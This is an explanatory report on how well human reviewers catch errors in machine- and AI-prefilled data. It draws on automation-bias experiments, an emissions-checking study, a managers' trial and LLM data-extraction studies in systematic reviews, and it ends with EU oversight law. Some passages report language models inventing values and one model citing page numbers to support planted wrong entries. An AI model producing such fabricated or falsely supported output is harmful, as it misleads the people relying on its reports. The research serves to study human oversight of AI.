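If people missed errors mainly because errors are rare, they should do well when errors are common. Several medical experiments show otherwise.

In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists still gave the right answer only about a fifth of the time. The ten correct suggestions may have created trust, but every radiologist saw them, so the study cannot show what difference they made. An experiment with 2,784 people checking emissions figures found no effect of the machine's early accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this kind of evidence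 as a signal that needs further testing, not as a demonstrated effect.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts (22%) contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the results, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each flawed draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the average physician missed two thirds of these drafts. Only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

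Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the missed errors, because the queue had only eighteen messages. Errors were not rare either, since more than a fifth of the drafts contained them. But the physicians did not also write replies from scratch, so some might have made the same mistakes without the drafts.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) did include unaided work. In the study, 120 medical students prescribed for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list of three or eight medicines included one dangerous for that patient. The students had no checking software for three of the patients. For another three, the software flagged the dangerous medicine, and for the other three it flagged a safe one instead.

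Students missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions without software, 8.3% when the software was right, and 77.8% when it was wrong. Wrong software raised the miss rate by about 29 percentage points compared with no software. Differences in student skill or patient difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap, because the same students worked under all three conditions and the researchers randomly assigned patients to conditions.

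The software was wrong for half of the patients it checked, so students' trust in it can't have come from its reliability. But the experimenters had told them that it was highly accurate, though occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check against a drug reference built into the system. Students who didn't open the reference had little chance of discovering how often the software was wrong. Similarly, a clerk who rarely checks pre-filled fields against the scan could miss most of the machine's errors and so keep trusting it.

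The results on data entry also show no simple decline in the share of errors caught as errors become rarer. The Japanese operators who read a colleague's work aloud caught about the same share of errors as Han and colleagues' reviewers, although the errors in the Japanese data were some 30 times rarer. The Swedish census checkers removed a larger share of the errors on the item where errors were rare than on the one where they were common. These tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but the results suggest that the difficulty of the item and the method of checking can outweigh it.

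### How far images and prose resemble fields

Radiologists have to interpret mammograms, and experts can disagree about them. The inexperienced radiologists' very low accuracy is therefore probably a poor guide to how clerks would do on printed totals and dates, though it may be a better guide to fields that need judgment.

Drafted replies also differ from fields in that a reply can be wrong because it leaves out a warning. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, even though an omission leaves no wrong word on the screen to notice. Forms still have an advantage, because a missing due date leaves an empty box.

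Reviewers also have to check a fluent paragraph fact by fact, and nothing on the screen separates the facts. A form divides the work into short, labeled values, which should make errors easier to catch. The Las Vegas students still missed wrong numbers, though, when each one had its own line.

In the gauge experiments, as in a queue of pre-filled fields, most items need no action. But a malfunction on a gauge disappeared after ten seconds, while a pre-filled value stays on the screen until the clerk moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar distinction between classic vigilance studies, which used signals that quickly vanished, and medical screening, where the image stays in view. A clerk whose attention drifts for ten seconds can still check the value afterward. A wrong value gets through when the clerk accepts it without checking, and pressure to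 finish the queue could make that more likely.

### A worse reviewer and better data

Suppose a machine gets 10% of 10,000 fields wrong and a clerk catches 80% of the errors. A new version gets 1% wrong, and the clerk's catch rate falls to 50%. These rates are assumptions, chosen to make the fall in the catch rate large.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields before review | 1,000 | 100 |
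| Errors the clerk catches | 800 | 50 |
| Errors left after review | 200 | 50 |
| Fields checked for each error caught | 12.5 | 200 |

The final data has a quarter as many errors as before, even though the clerk now misses half of the machine's errors. Had the catch rate stayed at 80%, only 20 errors would remain, so the clerk's lower catch rate accounts for 30 of the 50 that remain.

Apart from errors that reviewers introduce, a better machine makes the final data worse only if the reviewer's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the machine's error rate shrinks. In this example, the miss rate grows 2.5 times, from 20% to 50%, while the error rate shrinks tenfold. In Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, the miss rate was roughly twice as high with the most reliable alarm as with the least reliable one, but the most reliable alarm failed only one-fifth as often. Small improvements are riskier.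 If the machine's error rate falls only from 10% to 8% and the miss rate rises from 20% to 30%, the number of remaining errors rises from 200 to 240.

After the upgrade, review no longer saves money. At the prices used earlier, 50 cents to review a field and $100 for an error, checking all 10,000 fields costs $5,000. The clerk's 800 catches with the old version save $80,000, but the 50 catches with the new one save only $5,000. Review then just covers its cost, and even a few wrong changes by the clerk would make it lose money.

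One response is to review only the fields most likely to contain errors. Suppose the software's confidence scores pick out 1,000 fields that contain 60 of the 100 errors. The clerk now sees errors in 6% of fields instead of 1%. If that raises the catch rate to 75%, the clerk catches 45 errors, nearly as many as before, while reviewing a tenth as many fields. Nobody reviews the fields with the other 40 errors, so the benefit depends on how well the scores identify likely errors.

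The catch rate can also fall without any change in the clerk. Suppose that 900 of the old version's errors were easy to spot and 100 were hard, and that the clerk caught 750 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones. If the new version fixes all the easy errors and leaves the hard ones, the same clerk's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, even though the clerk is working just as carefully. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using the same kinds of targets at every level of rarity. Similarly, a company that compares catch rates before and after an upgrade would have to test its clerks on the same wrong values both times.

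## An experiment with 2,784 people checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people online to check values against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. On each screen, participants saw one table and one value attributed to AI, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers scored everyone on the same right and wrong values but varied the conditions of the review. The task is close to what a clerk does with a pre-filled field, except that the clerk usually has a whole form to check at once.

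Companies report emissions in three categories. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 everything else along its supply and sales chain. A typical screen read "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The participant found the right row and column and marked the value correct or incorrect. Under the rules at the bottom of the screen, a value had to cover the whole company, for example, and be an absolute amount in tonnes rather than a percentage.

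The researchers wrote the values by hand, without AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong. They copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Experts had established the correct answers in an earlier project.

Each participant saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted toward the score, and four of those had a wrong value. Accepting every table would have scored 43%, and rejecting every table 57%. Participants scored about 67%, which isn't much better than rejecting everything. Two very difficult tables account for much of the low score.

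### Four reasons to accept a wrong value

The design came from survey research. In 2012 Lyberg, who had described the Swedish coding tests, wrote a paper on the psychology of dependent verification with three colleagues, two of whom later worked on the emissions experiment. It set out four principles that could lead a checker to accept a wrong entry, and Beck and colleagues applied them to AI suggestions:

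- People try to save mental effort, so a clerk may accept a value because checking it is work.
- They rely on rules of thumb, such as judging a system by its first few answers.
- Liking or trusting a source can override their reasoning about the value itself.
- They expect a system to follow some logic and not to err at random, so a clerk who sees an odd expense code may assume there is a reason for it.

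To test the effect of effort, the researchers required half the participants to type the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong, while the other half only had to click. To test first impressions, they made the values in the first three tables all correct for some people and all wrong for others. They paid everyone £1.95 and offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. Random assignment to these three conditions produced eight groups.

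Researchers can't randomly assign attitudes to AI, so Beck and colleagues measured them a week before the emissions task, in a separate survey with six questions about AI and automation. They presented the task as unrelated to the survey. They did not test the expectation of logic, because they could not observe what people assumed about the system.

### What it costs to disagree

Participants who had to supply the correct value marked fewer values as wrong. As predicted, they confirmed more errors. But they also made fewer wrong changes and were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

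The article appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. In its abstract, Beck and colleagues report the same sample and main findings as the 2025 preprint, but in milder language. In the preprint's abstract, they had accused people who favored automation of "dangerous overreliance". In both abstracts, they mention that the typing requirement led people to accept more errors, but leave out that it also reduced wrong changes and did not lower accuracy.

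The mix of tables affects this result. With four wrong values and three correct ones, a fall of 3 percentage points in the catch rate lowers the summed accuracy of the seven tables by 12 points. For average accuracy to still rise by 2 points, the rate of wrong changes must fall by almost 9 points. Such a large drop was possible only because participants were making so many wrong changes to begin with. If the scored tables contained one error of each type the researchers planted, participants rejected about a third of the correct values, and roughly four fifths of those rejections came from a single difficult table.

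Invoice clerks presumably reject far fewer correct values. In the earlier example of 10,000 fields, the reviewer confirmed 40 errors and made about 10 wrong changes. If having to type corrections lowered the catch rate from 80% to 77%, the reviewer would confirm 46 errors, and wrong changes would have to fall from about 10 to 4 to keep the total number of mistakes from rising.

At least two things could explain why both kinds of flag became rarer. People may have raised their threshold for calling a value wrong because doing so now meant extra work. Looking for a replacement may also have led some people to reread the table and discover that the original value was right. This second explanation would mean that checking improved, but it doesn't account for the additional confirmed errors.

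Participants got credit for marking a wrong value as wrong, whatever they typed in its place, so the 68% also does not measure the accuracy of the final data.

Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the job if the loss of corrections is a problem, with one group judging the values and another replacing those the first group rejects. In an accounts department, the first clerk would flag a doubtful total with one click and a colleague would find the right one. Disagreeing would then take the first clerk no extra work, but two people would have to open the same document. The extra work might matter more in a real queue than it did here, since the researchers point out that typing corrections could become more of a burden in sessions longer than ten tables.

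### Bonuses, first impressions and time

The bonus had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because it was a weak incentive. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person offered it, or about 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues offer another explanation, that people were already trying hard and the difficulty of the tables limited their scores. Testing a larger bonus would help to distinguish between these explanations.

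Whether the first three values were right or wrong made no clear difference to how people judged the other seven. People may already have had firm opinions of AI that three tables couldn't change, or they may have judged each value on its own. Some probably also didn't notice that the early values were wrong, so they couldn't learn from the errors.

Time on the screen was a poor sign of careful checking. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on correct ones, and they averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In the statistical model, people who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. A supervisor could use time records to find a clerk who approves invoices in two seconds, but the records would be much less useful for finding one who looks at each invoice for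 a minute and still misses the mistake.

### People who like AI

Participants with more favorable attitudes to AI and automation confirmed more errors and were less accurate. Skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The pattern held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for demographics and time. They describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity.

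This is a correlation, so changing a clerk's opinion of AI might not change how well the clerk checks. The attitude scores also cover fewer than half the participants. Only 1,230 of the 3,187 people who took the survey came back for the emissions task, and the researchers filled the other 1,554 places with people who had not taken the survey. The newcomers performed about as well as the survey-takers who liked AI more.

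The experiment favored skeptics because most of the scored values were wrong. To illustrate with invented rates, a skeptic who catches 75% of errors and rejects 35% of correct values would score 71% on the seven tables, while an enthusiast who catches 60% and rejects 25% would score 66%. In a queue where 2% of values are wrong, the skeptic would score 65% and the enthusiast 75%. A company might still prefer the skeptic, since a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary query. But the experiment is not a good reason to choose reviewers by their opinion of AI.

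Beck and colleagues also make the milder, more plausible suggestion that AI researchers may miss errors when they check the output of their own systems, because they probably like AI more than most people do. The same could be true of the manager who chose the invoice software.

### Errors that look right

The type of error made a much larger difference than the typing requirement, the bonus or the early values.

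| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Altered digits or a made-up number | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A value that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

Participants could catch an altered number just by noticing that it wasn't in the table. A value from the wrong year was in the table, so they also had to read the row and column labels. A value that broke the rules could be in the cell where they expected the answer. To reject it, they had to know, for example, that a figure for only part of the company does not count.

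On an invoice, the software might break the company's rules by entering the total before tax instead of the total after tax. If it highlights the source, the clerk sees a printed value that matches the screen, as with an order date entered in the due-date field. The clerk has then checked that the software copied the value accurately, but not whether that value belongs in the field.

The same thing happened in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they misread useful evidence.

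People caught misplaced values only about 5 points less often than altered ones. The gap is smaller than one might expect, since a misplaced value does appear on the page. The screen may have helped by naming the year and scope in the same sentence as the value, so people knew exactly which labels to compare. A field marked "Date" on a crowded invoice gives much less guidance.

More than two thirds of people accepted the rule-breaking errors, which looks like rubber-stamping, but the responses to one correct value suggest another explanation. The value came from a table published by BlackBerry, and recognizing it as correct required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. One uses the local grid's average emissions, and the other reflects the company's electricity contracts. 79% of participants overruled the value, though someone who simply deferred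 to the AI would have accepted it.

Much of the trouble with the rules therefore seems to have been a lack of knowledge. Telling people to pay attention won't help them apply a distinction they don't know. Training might help, as might an automatic check that the lines and tax add up to the total. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because each participant saw at most seven wrong values across all the error types, and one unusually hard table could have changed a rate considerably.

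### No group without suggestions

The experiment has no group that extracted the values from the same tables unaided. Beck and colleagues list this among its limitations, and it is the main reason their results can't show whether pre-filling causes errors.

Nobody knows how many of the 69% who accepted the rule-breaking values would have entered the same wrong numbers if the field had been empty. The researchers chose the tables partly based on whether earlier non-expert annotators had agreed with each other and been right, so the set probably includes some tables that people get wrong even without a pre-filled value.

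*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment that did include people working without suggestions from a language model. In total, 410 people produced more than 7,000 labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. The researchers were worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. However, the tasks were subjective, with several defensible answers to each question, so the experiment can show whether suggestions change people's answers but not whether they cause clear-cut mistakes, such as a wrong invoice total.

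The emissions experiment is better evidence about what helps or hurts review once the suggestion is on the screen. Even on that question the evidence is limited, because the participants were crowdworkers who had read three screens of instructions. Clerks who see the same suppliers every month would know their documents much better.

### Managers reviewing budgets and job descriptions

A more recent trial tested people who review documents as part of their jobs. Bedard registered the plan in January 2026 as *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, and Wiles, Hsu and colleagues reported results that March in a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. The analysis included 813 managers in human resources or finance, who had 20 minutes to find planted errors in five job descriptions or five budget documents. Managers in the same field saw the same drafts, but the researchers told some that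 an AI tool had produced them, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee called Alex had.

Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41% of the planted errors. About three in ten of the items they flagged were not planted errors. It is unsurprising that they caught a smaller share than participants in the emissions experiment, because the managers had to search whole documents, while Beck and colleagues' participants knew exactly which value to check.

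The average catch rates for the three labels differed by less than half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Managers caught about as many errors in work attributed to a person as in work attributed to an AI tool. This suggests that trust in machines wasn't the main reason they missed errors, and that much of the problem is the difficulty of checking a finished draft, whoever wrote it. However, some managers may not have fully taken in the labels, since about a quarter of the AI-tool group later didn't correctly identify who had written the drafts.

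Most of the publicity concerned managers who said their organization already listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts, as 23% did in the initial survey of 1,261 managers. In this subgroup, the "AI employee" label reduced the F1 score for finding errors by 16% compared with the "AI tool" label. The share of errors caught fell by about a fifth, from 37% to about 30%. With the "AI employee" label, these managers also assigned less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and more to the AI, and were more likely to ask for a second reviewer.

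The result is plausible but tentative. If the 23% also holds for the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents, each label had only about 55 managers from such organizations. The public entry in the trial registry doesn't mention the subgroup. However, Wiles and colleagues also checked daily AI use, company size and working in the technology industry, and found that none of them produced the same pattern.

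Some accounts of the trial omit or blur these distinctions. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the firm that employed several of the researchers, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, without saying that this applied only to a subgroup. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports the subgroup correctly but adds that managers were most careful with work by a human, a difference that does not appear in the draft's averages. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a version with a new subtitle and the same 16% figure came out in July 2026.

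Nobody in the trial wrote a budget or job description from scratch, so it has the same gap as the emissions experiment. The trial also tested whether managers knew how well they had done. They could ask for another reviewer, which earned a reward if they had caught fewer than half the errors and a penalty if they had caught more. In the AI-tool group, 58% made the choice that matched their performance, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were no better at judging themselves. Their confidence was much the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

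## Human checks of language-model extraction in systematic reviews

Some medical studies of language models have also had people do the same work without a model, unlike the emissions experiment and the managers' trial. They used systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and combine their results. Researchers writing a review copy dozens of items from each paper into a form, such as the number of participants, their average age and the outcome in each group.

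Data extraction suits a test of pre-filling because the researchers define the items in advance, and a third person can settle any disagreement by rereading the paper. Medical reviews also have strict rules for how people extract data. Cochrane, which sets widely used standards for reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the plan for a new study. Teams short of time or money may have one person extract the data and another verify it, an approach called dependent verification.

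*GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI tools in reviews, warns that a wrong or missing result can corrupt the combined estimate without anyone noticing. Such extraction errors can persist because nobody is waiting for the correct value, whereas a supplier whose payment goes astray will usually complain.

### Six reviews with and without Claude

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025), Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues tested pre-filling in six ongoing reviews. Two teams extracted the same 9,341 items from 63 studies. On one team, Anthropic's model Claude (version 2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified it. On the other team, one person extracted the data and a second verified it, as Gartlehner's 2024 talk *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* explains. Adjudicators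 who did not know which team had used Claude compared the two sets of data and checked the papers wherever the sets differed.

The table combines the published results with the error types and times from a 2025 version of the talk. A major error is one that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it.

| | Claude, then a person | One person, then another |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 91.0% | 89.0% |
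| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The team with Claude was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. But in a review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, the team with Claude took 85 minutes per study, compared with 60 for the other team. Gartlehner and colleagues also had trouble tracking time consistently.

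The difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published confidence intervals, 90.4% to 91.6% and 88.3% to 89.6%, do not overlap, but they are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent. Items from the same paper are not independent, because one confusing table can cause errors in a dozen of them. In the 2024 talk, the interval for accuracy in the first two reviews was more than twice as wide as independent items would give. Widening the final intervals by the same factor would make them overlap.

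The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model "can improve accuracy". The published version says only that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative", a claim that fits the evidence better.

Both teams probably made more errors than the table shows. The adjudicators checked the papers only where the teams disagreed, so if both teams missed the same item, it counted as correct. But some disagreements involved no error. The teams differed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so there were at least about 260 items where they differed and neither was wrong. The definitions were sometimes vague, so one team might, for example, take the results for everyone assigned to a treatment while the other took the results for those who followed the protocol.

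Invented data was the only type of error more common with Claude, at about 75 items compared with 47 without it. A checker should find this type the easiest to reject, because the value isn't in the paper. Yet the published abstract reports higher precision (the share of extracted values that are right) for the team with Claude, at 99.2% compared with 98.9%. The preprint and the 2025 talk reverse those two figures, which fits the counts of invented data better.

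### Why the results do not give a catch rate

On both teams, the checker could see a first draft. The study therefore compares Claude with a person as the first extractor, and provides little evidence on whether seeing a draft makes people miss errors. If the checkers had approved everything, the two accuracy figures would be those of the drafts and could still have been this close.

Calculating the catch rate (c) requires Claude's error rate before review (e), which neither the published abstract nor the two talks give. If wrong changes by reviewers were negligible, c = 1 − r/e, where r is the error rate after review. Since r is 0.09, the catch rate depends almost entirely on e.

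| Claude's error rate before checking | Catch rate that would leave 9.0% wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 70% |

Gartlehner's talks report one figure for Claude's unchecked output, from an earlier test in which Claude 2 got 96.3% of 160 items right. That figure can't replace the missing one. If the error rate before checking had been 3.7%, the checkers would have had to more than double the errors to finish at 9.0%. The earlier test was also much easier. It used ten open-access reports of randomized trials, mostly well written, and prompts the researchers had refined for each of the 16 items. Four of the six later reviews included studies that were not randomized trials, and several covered behavioral or social programs, which papers tend to describe less uniformly than drugs.

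Reviewers of pre-filled forms in the Shanghai trial caught between 54% and 71% of the software's errors. For the checkers to have matched them, Claude would have had to get between 20% and 31% of the items wrong. The older versions may have made that many errors, but this is a guess.

Missed data made up about 60% of the errors on both teams, and it is hard for a checker to catch. If the draft gives 84 participants, the checker can look for that number in one or two places. If the draft lists the number of dropouts as "not reported", the checker has to read the whole paper to be sure. *GUEST* recommends asking the tool for a quote or page number with every value, which helps the checker confirm reported values but not find missed data.

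Models are prone to omitting data. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) tested models on extracting data for meta-analyses. The extracted values were mostly right, but every model left out key information. Prompts tailored to the task recovered some of it. Still, Gartlehner and colleagues' human-only team missed slightly more data than the team with Claude, so careless checking of model output can't be the whole explanation for missed data.

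Two smaller studies come closer to measuring what review adds. *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment* (2025) covers 107 trials of complementary medicine. The models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Moonshot-v1-128k were at least 95% accurate alone and at least 97% accurate with human help. If the true figures were exactly 95% and 97%, the net reduction in errors was 40%. Because both figures are lower limits, the reduction could be smaller or larger. It would be 25% if accuracy rose from 96% to 97%, and 80% if it rose from 95% to 99%.

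The other study, *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), tested LEADS, a language model built for searching and reading medical literature. In the pilot, two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks. They could see the model's answers for a random half of the tasks and worked alone on the rest. They were 85% accurate with the answers and 80% without them, and the answers cut the average time per task from 114 seconds to 83.

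In this study the same people worked with and without a draft, a comparison Gartlehner and colleagues did not make. But there were only two of them, and even if all the tasks were independent, a gap of 5 points would be less than twice its standard error. The two researchers said that the model's answers needed checking but helped them find the right part of the paper quickly, a benefit that does not depend on the answer being right.

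### People checking people

The human process in these comparisons is not very accurate either. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a randomized crossover trial in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments. The crossover trial measured errors in two-by-two tables, which record how many people in each group did and did not have the outcome.

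Before double-checking, the students made at least one error in 64.65% of the drug trials and 59.90% of the others. Double-checking reduced these rates to 44.88% and 39.54%, correcting about a third of the faulty extractions.

Counting errors by study makes the checkers look worse than counting them by number would. If a table has four numbers and counts as wrong when any of them is wrong, a checker who fixes two of three errors gets the same score as one who fixes none. If errors in each number are independent, an error rate of 64.65% per study corresponds to about 23% per number, and 44.88% to about 14%, so the check removed closer to 40% of the individual errors. The trial's cell counts showed a similar pattern, but the students' error rates were high by any measure, and most of the students had probably done little extraction before.

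Gartlehner's 2025 talk cites error rates from earlier studies of 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data alone, 16% to 24% when a second person verified it, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted it independently. Because the ranges come from several studies, they can't be compared precisely. Taken at face value, they imply that verification by a second person removes roughly 30% to 55% of errors, in line with the students' result.

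They also make independent extraction look only slightly better than verification, a much smaller advantage than double entry had in the typing experiments. One reason may be that extracting data from a research paper takes more judgment than typing, so two people are more likely to make the same mistake.

If the people checking Claude's drafts removed the same 30% to 55% of errors as people checking a colleague's work, the drafts had errors in 13% to 20% of items. In that case, there would be no special problem with checking a machine's work. However, the published results are equally consistent with better or worse checking.

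### Two trials that have yet to report

Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*, published the plan for a trial that randomly assigns participants to one of the two methods in the title. Those in the AI group have a model extract the data and then verify it themselves. The human double extraction group is twice as large. Everyone extracts the size of each group and the number of people who had the outcome from ten randomized trials, which come from a database of known extraction errors in sleep medicine. Peng and colleagues planned to publish the results in 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

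The trial should give a much fairer estimate of final accuracy than a comparison of two teams, because AI use is assigned at random. It may be less useful for estimating the catch rate. With two groups in each source trial, there are only about 40 numbers to extract, and a good model might get two of them wrong. The catch rate would then measure only how people handled those two errors, however many participants there were.

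The planned 2026 study will cover more material. Its researchers will use Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, to extract 44 independent items from each of 100 trials in children. As in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, one team will have a person verify Claude's output, the other will have a second person verify a colleague's extraction, and a blinded adjudicator will settle the differences.

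The researchers also intend to examine Claude's output from before the human check, data missing from the earlier study. But they plan to compare it only with the items on which the two finished data sets disagree. If Claude gives the wrong average age, the checker corrects it, and the human team also has the right one, the finished data sets agree and the item drops out of the analysis. This would exclude most of the errors that the checker caught but keep many of those that the checker missed.

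An analysis limited to those items would make the checkers look far worse than they were. The team can easily avoid this by comparing Claude's first output with the final values for all 4,400 items, since it will have all the data it needs.

### What newer models get wrong

Gartlehner and colleagues tested Claude versions from 2023 and 2024. Much better models have since replaced them, but papers from 2026 still report many extraction errors. In one example from *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one error in 8 of 12 rows and left out 2 more when asked to extract a table of cancer results in a single pass. The example is meant to show why a single pass fails, so it is presumably worse than average. The same model got the whole table right when the paper's system split the work into steps.

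That system sends people only the values it marks as low or medium confidence, usually no more than 10% of the total.

*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a case study in health economics, found an average accuracy of 72.9%, with a range of 58% to 88% across individual studies. The AI did best on patients' use of health care, at 84%, and worst on basic study characteristics, at 63%. It got a quarter of the costs wrong. At the average accuracy, a reviewer who caught 70% of the errors would still leave about 8% of the items wrong, close to the final error rate in Gartlehner and colleagues' study.

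Measured accuracy depends heavily on how strictly researchers score the output. *ReviewPilot* (2026) presents a system in which 70% to 71% of fields fully matched the reference answer and came with a quote that software could find in the paper, compared with 53% to 56% for a single prompt. A field with the right value can fail this test because its quote was badly copied, so the remaining fields are not all errors. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the quote supports the value, which *ReviewPilot* says someone still has to check.

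Switching to another model may help less than expected. In tests on four sets of clinical papers, *EviStreams* (2026) found that changing the model or the extraction procedure moved the F1 score by only a few points, and not always in the same direction. Its remedy is to let reviewers write hints, rules and examples for each field before extraction starts, so that they contribute their knowledge before there is a machine answer to accept.

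None of these four papers measures how many errors people catch. Published reviews that use the new models sometimes report what their checkers changed. For *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* (2026), a GPT-5 model extracted data from 76 publications and two people checked the output in turn. They made minor amendments for 43 of the publications, mostly to make descriptions consistent or to calculate figures that the publications did not state. These amendments show that the checkers did not accept all of the output unchanged, but they do not show what share of the errors the checkers caught.

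Vendors' figures need similar care. Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, says that a randomized trial with 5,100 data points found a rate of hallucinations, or invented values, of 1.0%, the same as for experienced human reviewers. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, 0.8% of items were hallucinations while 9.0% were wrong, so a low hallucination rate does not rule out many omissions.

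### Whether people and models fail on different fields

A reviewer is most useful where the model is weak and the reviewer is strong. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, looked for such differences in 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, each with 185 fields to fill in. These were medical records, not papers in a systematic review, but the task is similar. The best of three small models that can run on an ordinary computer was 86% accurate, compared with 98.4% for a research assistant working by hand.

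The model did best on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), and worse on free text (80.0%) and categories (77.3%), where it had to interpret negations or match a doctor's wording to a fixed list. It made few medical errors but broke the rules of the form, for example by failing to split a nodule's three dimensions across three fields. With 157 category fields, the weighted average of these percentages is about 78%, which does not match the model's overall score, so the order of the field types is more believable than the exact figures.

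Li, Deslandes and colleagues conclude that the model should write the draft, automatic rules should catch formatting errors, and people should concentrate on the fields that need interpretation, but they did not test this arrangement. With drafts from this model, reviewers would have to catch 89% of the errors to match the assistant's accuracy, assuming they introduced none of their own. None of the reviewers of pre-filled values discussed so far caught close to that share.

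Because people and the model make different errors, the best place to measure rubber-stamping would be in fields that people fill in correctly by hand but the model gets wrong.

Comparing independent extractions also catches more errors when the extractions contain different errors, and this seems to apply even to two runs of one model. Gartlehner's 2024 talk reports that the researchers gave Claude 2 the same papers and prompts again four weeks after the first test. The error rate was 3.1%, compared with 3.7% the first time, but only one error fell on the same variable in both runs. Comparing the runs would therefore have flagged five of the first run's six errors, and reviewers would have had to check about ten mismatches among 160 items. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but repeating the test with a new model would take almost no effort.

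Models can also be poor checkers when they start from someone else's answer. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from ten sources and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review it. The model flagged only 2 of 61 wrong cells (about 3%), which were one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of random text. It approved all seven wrong descriptions of a study's objective and all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped with those of another row or column. It often cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries.

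In Gartlehner's small test, by contrast, Claude 2 extracted the data itself rather than reviewing anyone's entries, and comparing its answers with the human ones revealed 21 minor human errors. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but some researchers already keep human and model extraction separate. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* (2026), two people finished extracting the data before they looked at Claude Sonnet 4.5's output.

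## What the law asks of human reviewers and how to test a review queue

Cochrane's rule that two people extract data independently is a professional standard. European Union (EU) law also requires a person to oversee some uses of AI. The most important provisions for people who check pre-filled data are Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

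### Article 14 and Article 22

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must enable these people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

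Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure the rate. It requires a second reviewer only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. For those systems, two people must separately verify each identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. Both would presumably see the system's answer, so this is still dependent verification.

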